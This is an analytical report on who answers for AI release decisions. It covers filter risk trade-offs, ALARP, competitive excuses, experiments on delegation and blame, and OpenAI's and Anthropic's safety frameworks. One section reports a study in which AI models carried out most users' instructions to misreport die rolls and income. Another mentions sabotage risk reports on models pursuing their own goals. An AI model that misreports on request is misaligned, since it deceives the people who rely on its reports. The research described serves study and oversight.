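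If the developer can trace a death to its decision to relax a filter, it may owe the family compensation even if that decision was right. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's approach cannot explain why, because on that approach the victim had already received a complete justification when she accepted a good gamble.

### Who may set the ratio

Consent only partly settles when foreseen harm may be accepted. An adult nurse can accept the risk that a looser filter poses to herself, but she can't consent on behalf of the people whom other users might poison. Hansson points out that if everyone had to consent to every risk, each of us could stop the others from driving cars or lighting coal fires. We also can't just ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions, because reasonable people follow different rules for dealing with risk.

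Hansson starts instead from a right not to have others expose us to risk, and looks for exceptions. He rejects a rule that allows a risk whenever the total benefit outweighs it, because that lets some people exploit others. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would ban driving, since a person's driving rarely benefits the others it puts at risk. He ends with a rule that a risk must be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under this rule, the developer would have to show that people who never use the assistant get a fair share of its benefits, perhaps through better treatment from nurses who use it.

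It is then a problem if the person who chooses the ratio gains from the choice and bears little of the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looking for troubling combinations. The developer's product team benefits from relaxing the filter and decides whether to do it, while many of the people at risk have no say. The developer can also be biased towards caution. One poisoning reported in the newspapers could frighten it into making the filter so strict that it fails millions of people, few of whom will complain.

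Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better incentives when outsiders bear the harm. A regulator would be poorly placed to choose the filter's settings every week, but it could decide how many wrongful refusals must be avoided to justify one more dangerous miss. The company would then measure the error rates and find the best filter. If no regulator has set this ratio, someone at the company chooses it. The company could at least record the ratio in advance, with the reasons and the name of the person who chose it.

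### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law limits the risks a company may accept by requiring it to reduce them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The main case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's test. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a precaution out only if it can prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

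The gross disproportion test is stricter than comparing totals. The strict filter causes about 1,000 refusals for each miss it prevents. If a regulator decides that one miss is as bad as 500 refusals, a simple comparison favours relaxing the filter. But if a burden is grossly disproportionate only when it is three times the benefit, the strict filter has to stay, because 1,000 is only twice 500. The multiple of three is invented, and HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts towards gross disproportion. The test also dealt with costs to the mine's owner, so it is unclear how to count refusals, which mostly burden users.

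The ALARP test is easier to apply to a third option, in which the developer relaxes the filter but sends the conversations that only the strict filter would block to a slower second check. There are about 900,000 of these a week, and about one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the second check catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the others, the assistant misses 550 dangerous conversations a week, compared with 1,000 under the relaxed filter alone, and wrongly refuses about 145,000 harmless ones instead of 100,000. At one cent per conversation, the check costs about $9,000 a week. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a death, that is about $20,000 for each life saved, and the developer would struggle to call it grossly disproportionate. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the developer would also have to subtract any savings of its own from the cost, such as those from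 handling fewer complaints.

Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. Many industries combine it with fixed limits. In Britain's nuclear industry, a plant that poses a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 to a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between these limits.

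### Risk thresholds for AI

A limit of this kind is a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues define by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year. If the relaxed filter's risk fell evenly on the 100 million users, it would add about one in two million to each user's risk and stay within that limit, even though 47 people would die. If half of those deaths occurred among one million vulnerable users, their risk would be more than 20 times the limit. Regulators often have another threshold for accidents that kill many people at once, but it would not cover 47 separate deaths, so the developer would also need a limit on total deaths.

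A developer that copies a risk limit from another industry still has to decide what risk is acceptable, because existing limits differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British limits for transporting dangerous substances are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Some regulators are also deliberately stricter about large disasters. Under the Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. A developer that followed the Dutch approach would have to be stricter about a man-made epidemic than about separate poisonings that killed the same number of people.

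Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies first set a risk threshold, a limit on how much risk they will accept. A company might decide, for example, that a model may not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. The company then traces how a model's abilities could lead to such an attack and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes its capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues would base everyday decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not dictate them until those estimates improve.

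The main reason to set a limit in advance is to stop a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found must be tolerable. But setting it early is not enough, since the team with the 5% pass mark did that too.

A fixed limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or separate assessors for each step towards a harm, so that no one person can steer the final estimate. That would help with bias, but assessors would still have little evidence on rare disasters.

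### "A rival would release it anyway"

Developers sometimes defend a risky release by saying that a competitor would soon release something just as dangerous, and some safety policies now allow for this. Thompson replies that the company still made the release, but this does not settle how far a competitor's plans can justify it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's bowl of beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, so no villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet the villagers are as hungry as the week before. Glover concludes that a person who causes an imperceptible part of a harm is answerable for a share of it. His conclusion answers a developer who says its model is only a tiny part of the problem, but it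 is less useful against one who says a single competitor would do all the same damage.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners who can be rescued if four people stand on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person will take your place if you leave, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. Parfit says you should save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. By the same reasoning, releasing a model adds less harm if the harm would have happened without the release.

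But a developer that uses this argument must apply it to the benefits as well. If 60% of the dangerous users whom the strict filter turns away would get the same help from a rival, relaxing the filter adds only 360 dangerous conversations that would not have happened elsewhere, instead of 900. If 60% of the people with harmless questions would also get an answer from the rival, the change spares only 360,000 of them a real loss, and the break-even ratio is still about 1,000 refusals to one miss. Competition strengthens the case for relaxing the filter only if dangerous users are more likely than harmless ones to find a substitute. They may be, since someone planning a poisoning has more reason to keep looking, but the developer would need evidence.

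If the rival is six months behind, an early release adds six months of harm and takes away time that hospitals or software companies could have used to prepare. It may also prompt the rival to hurry. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Parfit also describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither person's shot makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit argues that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two developers that release equally dangerous models in the same week are in a similar position, and neither can excuse itself by saying that the other's release would have caused the harm anyway. The comparison is weaker when the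 rival might release a model but hasn't, because only one developer has acted so far.

A developer is accountable for releasing a model even if a rival would otherwise have released one. That may justify the release if the rival's model is more dangerous and users switch to the safer one. Glover discusses a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. He worries that people who follow it may care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the people who get hurt, and a company that stayed out of the market for that reason alone could leave users worse off. But if the company releases its model and someone dies, the family can question only that company, because the rival has not yet released its model.

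## Experiments and surveys on shared and delegated decisions

Economists have tested whether people are more willing to cause harm when someone else would probably cause it anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Participants learned only afterwards that laboratories had no use for the mice and would otherwise have gassed them all. In the experiment, 124 people decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Everyone who chose the money got it, but if even one person in a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

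Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group contained at least one person who took it, so every mouse in the group condition died. If groups made no difference, a gap this large between the two percentages would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is fairly weak evidence by itself. But a second experiment, in which people either kept €10 or gave €15 to a charity for children with cancer, had a similar result. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of the 120 in groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation.

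### When one person's choice matters

In the mouse experiment, a person's refusal to take the money was pivotal, meaning that it changed the outcome, only if the other seven people also refused. Suppose each of the seven refuses with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that all seven refuse is then 0.6 to the seventh power, or 2.8%, so a person who refuses gives up €10 for a 2.8% chance of saving eight mice. If he cares only about results, he should refuse only if the eight mice are worth more than about €357 to him. If the decision were his alone, they would only have to be worth more than €10.

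Most participants thought they mattered more than they did. Given how often people in the charity groups gave, one person's giving had about a 0.2% chance of deciding the outcome. In the mouse experiment, a quarter of the people in groups put their own chance above 35%. Those who thought their choice more likely to matter took the money less often. That doesn't prove the belief drove the choice, because someone who wants €10 may convince himself that the others will take it. However, Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the odds in the charity experiment, and on average their estimates were close to the participants'.

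Groups became more selfish in a second round. After people learned that somebody in their group had cancelled the donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone. In each experiment, about 18% of those who were certain that their choice made no difference still turned the money down, which is consistent with Solzhenitsyn's principle about the lie.

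In another version of the charity experiment, 240 people chose in turn and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Once anyone had cancelled the donation, about 95% of the people who chose later kept the money. Of these experiments, this version is the closest to the case of a developer who says that a rival has already released a similar model. The developer has a weaker excuse than those later participants, though, because a second dangerous model may reach new users or do new kinds of damage, while a donation can only be cancelled once.

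Approval inside a company can follow the opposite rule, under which a single "no" stops a release. With eight approvers, one person's refusal changes the outcome only if the other seven all say yes. If each of them says yes with probability 0.4, the chance of that is 0.4 to the seventh power, or 0.16%. One refusal is then even less likely to matter than in the mouse experiment, but only because somebody else will almost certainly stop the release. If all eight people say yes with probability 0.4, the harm happens 98% of the time when one "yes" is enough to cause it, and less than 0.1% of the time when all eight must agree.

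Approvers who say yes to nearly everything change the picture.

| Chance that each of the other seven says yes | Chance that your "no" matters if one "yes" is enough | Chance that your "no" matters if one "no" stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8% | 0.16% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | 48% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 93% |

The table treats the approvers' decisions as independent. In practice, the approvers may all read the same test summary and work for the same chief executive, so they will tend to say yes together. A lone objector is therefore more likely to decide the outcome than the table indicates.

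A veto helps only if people use it, and an approver may sign without reading the file because she expects seven others to check it. Falk and colleagues did not test a veto rule, so the last column shows when a refusal would matter but not whether anyone would refuse.

### Leaving the choice to a deputy

People can also distance themselves from a selfish decision by getting someone else to make it. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

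Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets blamed when a decision is delegated. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points. One member, the boss, could give everyone five points, or give nine each to himself and a deputy and one each to the two receivers. He could also let the deputy choose between the same two splits. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from other members.

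When the boss imposed the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he left the choice to the deputy and the deputy imposed the same split, receivers took an average of 1.31 points from the boss and 3.96 from the deputy. Bosses seem to have expected this, since 56% of 36 bosses delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% of 35 when receivers could not. Delegating also gave bosses the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

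In other groups, which played ten rounds, receivers remained lenient toward bosses who delegated, and bosses delegated more often in the later rounds. Bosses could also shift some blame to chance by letting a die decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. When the die produced that split, receivers took 2.98 points from the bosses, compared with 4.64 when bosses chose it directly.

The bosses in this experiment had a better excuse than most company bosses would, because they gave no orders and the deputy was free to be fair. A chief executive who leaves a release decision to the head of product has usually chosen her, and may have set her launch date and her bonus. An experiment by Coffman (2011), described by Bartling and Fischbacher, suggests that delegation can reduce punishment even when the deputy has less freedom. In it, a person could take money from an intermediary, leaving him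 less to share with someone else. Onlookers punished that person less than one who kept the money directly.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each choice raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose that half of all bosses delegate, the rest choose a fair split, and 40% of deputies choose an unfair one. Before anyone acts, the chance of an unfair split is 20%. Delegating raises it to 40%, and the deputy's unfair choice raises it to 100%, so the boss is responsible for 20 of the 80 added points, or a quarter. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions. As a moral standard, it has the odd consequence that no boss is responsible if every boss delegates, because the chance then starts at 40% and delegating adds nothing. Executives who leave risky choices to subordinates would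 likewise look blameless in an industry where doing so is routine.

### Telling a machine what result to get

A person can also ask for misconduct without saying so explicitly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch die rolls in private and report the results. Participants were paid one cent for each pip they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, with 597 participants, some reported their own rolls and the rest instructed a machine to report for them.

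About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll, and to about 50% among those who chose example data to train it. The remaining group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% asked for full accuracy. A second study with 801 people, about half of whom chose to delegate when they had the option, gave similar results.

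A manager who tells her staff to get the failure rate below 5% by September is doing something like turning the dial. She has made it easier for them to drop the difficult tests and for her not to know about it, even though she told nobody to do this and may sincerely not want them to.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for an AI model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines for more. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people did ask machines for slightly more cheating, telling them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

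The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of them, even though they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Warnings reduced the models' compliance, and the most effective one explicitly forbade misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The human refusals matter in any case, because they are an informal safeguard. An evaluator told to make the numbers look good may refuse. If the developer gives the evaluator's work to an AI agent, that safeguard depends on how the developer trained the agent.

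### From small stakes to executives

Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating on the laboratory die task predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but none of those studies concerned executives.

The games leave out much of what an executive faces. Participants risked a few euros or cents, often anonymously, and had no reason to cause harm except the money. An executive may stand to gain millions, which could strengthen the temptation, but she also has a reputation to lose and may face a lawsuit. She may also sincerely believe that the release will do more good than harm, and she could be right. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often executives accept harms they would reject if deciding alone. The direction of the effects is more credible because it appeared with different kinds of harm and persisted or grew with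 practice.

At least one executive is on record as reasoning this way. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding losses at the energy company Enron, as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief. He added that this did not excuse him.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Making people explain their decisions fixes these problems only under certain conditions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the person reached the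 decision.

People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it. Having to report to a chief executive who is known to want the launch may therefore make an evaluator's report worse. When people have already committed themselves to a decision, having to answer for it leads them to look for justifications, so asking an approver to defend a release after the announcement will produce a better defence of the release but probably not a better decision.

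What people have to answer for also matters. Others may judge a decision by its results (outcome accountability) or by how the person made it (process accountability), including what evidence she sought, which alternatives she considered and whether she listened to objections. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, people who had put money into a losing product were less inclined to put in more if they expected others to judge their decision process instead of the results.

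Judging decisions by their outcomes works badly when disasters are rare. An approver who accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe with each release has about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten releases. If the record is clean, the approver will look wiser than a colleague who delayed one of the releases. The receivers in Zurich made a similar mistake when they took 1.31 points from bosses whose deputies turned out to be unfair but only 0.24 from bosses whose deputies were fair, although all of these bosses had made the same choice to delegate.

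Outcomes are a better guide when there are many of them. A developer choosing between a strict and a relaxed filter can learn a good deal from the filter's error rates, and the person in charge of the filter should have to answer for them. Process accountability also has a weakness, because people can complete a checklist without asking whether the tests were any good. This is harder for an approver who has to explain why she believed the tests than for one who only has to show that they took place.

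Accountability can also make people favor the status quo too strongly. In a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants judged whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be on the market. Having to justify their answer strengthened their preference for leaving things as they were. An approver who has to justify decisions might likewise hold back a useful new model and leave a harmful old one running.

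### What experts recommend and what engineers report

Experts on AI governance largely agree about what developers should do before a release. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible practices, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that developers of the most advanced systems should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. A later survey of 76 experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), also found wide support for risk assessments and outside audits before release.

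People agree easily with a proposal when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks. A respondent can favour a risk assessment without saying who should read it or whether a bad result should delay a launch by three months. Both surveys are therefore better evidence about which checks specialists consider reasonable than about who should be able to stop a release.

Engineers also report noticing problems that they can do little about. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the respondent's industry should exist at all. Insecurity in their own lives and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do, and even fairly powerful engineers often failed to get a concern resolved. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on her job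 has less freedom to object than a colleague with savings and citizenship, even if the company gives them the same right to speak up.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who work on AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*. They found that product launches took priority over ethics work, that the benefits of this work were hard to express in the metrics companies reward, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships it relied on. People who raised problems often took some personal risk.

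People with a grievance are more likely to answer these surveys and give interviews, so the studies cannot show how common the experience is. Most of these workers were also not employed by the developers of the most advanced models. The studies give only the workers' side. If a manager looked into a concern, reasonably judged it minor and never told the engineer why, the engineer may report that she ignored it.

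## What developers' written rules say about who decides

For the most severe risks, an engineer who wants to know who can stop a dangerous release can look in the developer's safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI in its list of companies with frameworks.

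### Who recommends, who approves and who can stop a release

OpenAI's main policy on severe risks is its *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent of the *Preparedness Framework* is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the company keeps a public log of the revisions (Anthropic, 2026).

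| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments | Anthropic assesses the risks in a Risk Report, which outsiders may review |
| Who approves a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | Until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the log names nobody for later versions |
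| Who can stop a release | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The company says it is free to pause; the log names no person or body |
| Who can change the rules | Senior staff propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department runs the process | The company, which publishes each new version |
| Who is told afterwards | The board committee, about important changes to the governance framework; the public, through reports on each model | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through regular briefings; the public, through Risk Reports |

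The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board.

Other companies' frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that grades AI companies, compared 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers generally could not tell who had the last word or a veto. They also checked whether each company had an executive dedicated to risk. On this measure, Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI scored zero.

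### A dangerous model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages for a new model. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI's staff then use it while the company tests and monitors its behaviour, and customers get it last. The model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. OpenAI says it may discuss the conclusions with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not see every case.

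Before a public release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with warning levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but the tests only approximate the real danger, so a high score does not prove that the model has one. OpenAI therefore looks at other evidence, such as outside evaluations and experts' attempts to misuse the model, before it makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It says it has sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous ability because it could not rule that out.

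In this case, the Safety Advisory Group concludes that the model exceeds the capability threshold. It recommends a strict filter on biology questions and limiting access to laboratories that OpenAI has checked. The head of sales objects that the filter will turn away thousands of students. The chief executive can accept the group's advice or reject it and choose a looser filter. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model this capable until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but the chief executive has the final say on what is sufficient.

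OpenAI then has to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. For example, it might write that the looser filter is acceptable as long as it stops 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If the filter stops only 80% in a later test, an evaluator can show that the original reason no longer applies, and whoever keeps the model running has to find a new one.

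The Frontier Governance Framework does not make clear who must give that reason. OpenAI writes that a model with an acceptable risk "may be approved" but does not say by whom, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. It makes two legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. Investigators could not identify the executive who chose the looser filter from either entity's name.

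In the example, the board's safety committee could intervene before the launch, but only if its members learned in time that the chief executive had overruled his advisers. According to The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, OpenAI said the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The article questioned the committee's independence because its members also sat on the company's wider board, although Sam Altman had by then left the committee.

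The advisers in turn depend on the staff who study each danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, which could make it easier to know whom to ask about biological weapons. Constantin worries that no single team has an overview of all the risks any more, in which case Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to provide one.

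### The same model at Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it was about to reach the next level without adequate safeguards. An employee who thought the safeguards were too weak could point to that promise and ask why work was continuing.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's evaluators would have compared the biological-weapons model with the policy's thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have decided whether its safeguards were good enough. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.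 At least one of the two people making the decision was employed to work on the policy, and the public knew which positions were responsible.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 requires the company to publish safety goals and Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its deployed models. This addresses a weakness of judging each risk or model separately. But the company also dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

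Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful competitors carry on, and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and that these choices matter a great deal when many developers can build powerful systems. The argument about competition is strongest when a rival is close behind and has worse safeguards. If the rival's safeguards are just as good, it is less clear what the public gains from Anthropic staying ahead.

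Readers of version 3.0 asked for clarification, and in April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This is much weaker than a promise to pause. Suppose the filter for the biological-weapons model is not ready and a rival is two months behind. Under the first version, the employee only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now she has to persuade her superiors that stopping is wise, when they have the most to lose by it.

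*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the critic Nathan Calvin's list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, which includes the lost promise. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biology questions very aggressively and supported a California safety law. As thezvi notes, these steps cost the company a good deal, though in several cases other considerations had left it little choice. The steps are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't show who could make those leaders stop if they wanted to go ahead.

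Later in April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. In the example, the trustees could send the Risk Report to biologists whom Anthropic's managers had not handpicked. The new powers would help the trustees discover that the filter was weak, but would not let them hold back the model.

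### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

To apply a rule about dangerous models, someone must first decide whether a model is dangerous, which can be harder than deciding what to do next. Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because a few hours of tests can't show whether a model has crossed it. In April 2026 it clarified that a model crosses the threshold if it doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate take one.

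Under version 2.2, if a model crossed an earlier threshold of this kind, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on those judgments.

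For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and a large amount of unpublished data. By the autumn, METR had agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days after that review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a particular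 model and the other about the direction of Anthropic's research. But an employee who wanted to know which safeguards now applied would have to ask whoever interprets the policy, and that person has a lot of control over the decision.

Outside reviewers can make it harder to distort such an interpretation. METR had no vote on Anthropic's decisions, and Anthropic could remove private information from METR's published review. But METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, which limits how much the company could hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments. A model may well find errors that staff have missed, but its developer trained it and nobody can hold it accountable for a bad review.

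### When the rules depend on rivals

Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

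As with the relaxed filter, the case for such a clause is strongest if dangerous users are more likely than harmless ones to switch to the rival. But SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors and warned that this could weaken everyone's standards over time.

For example, suppose three companies have filters that catch 99%, 98% and 90% of dangerous requests. The two stricter companies have each promised only to stay a little better than the least careful one, so both loosen their filters to 91%. The first company now misses nine dangerous requests in 100 instead of one, without breaking its promise. If a newcomer then releases a model with a filter that catches 80%, the others can all loosen theirs, and each can truthfully say that another company moved first.

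OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the condition. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a better protection for biological and chemical weapons. To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with these weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous model that a rival released last month can't make OpenAI's new one look harmless. But the comparison only determines whether the model counts as dangerous, and OpenAI can still consider the rival's model when it chooses safeguards.

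### Clear procedures without named owners

SaferAI's researchers scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

| | Median score | Score for copying the best practice of every company |
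|---|---|---|
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, which should also be the easiest area for a company to improve. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance that a new model will help start an epidemic, but banks and airlines worked out long ago how to make someone responsible for a risk. Even so, the median company scored 0% on having a dedicated risk executive. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described one in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit.

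Most companies scored reasonably well on having a go/no-go procedure but badly on naming risk owners. This is partly because a procedure can get half marks for requiring a certain filter on any model able to help with biological weapons, even if it names nobody to decide whether the filter works.

Naming an owner is also more awkward for a company. A list of owners may be out of date within months, as OpenAI's changes to its Preparedness work suggest, whereas a rule about filters still applies after a reorganisation. An executive whose job title appears next to "biological weapons" may worry about being sued or scapegoated. Her colleagues may also resist, because real authority would let her delay their launches. Companies have fair reasons to keep individuals' names private, but they could avoid most of these problems by publishing the job title and its powers instead.

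The lack of an owner matters more because the rules are imprecise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Two honest executives could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Most companies also write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", so the outcome depends heavily on which executive is in charge.

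These scores measure what companies have written down. SaferAI looked for commitments without judging their quality, so a careless company could score well, while a careful one with a short document would score badly. The benchmark is also debatable, because its criteria come from an earlier proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, and because the industries it draws on had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural for such a young field. It concludes that the frameworks are more useful to the companies, as drafts to improve, than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

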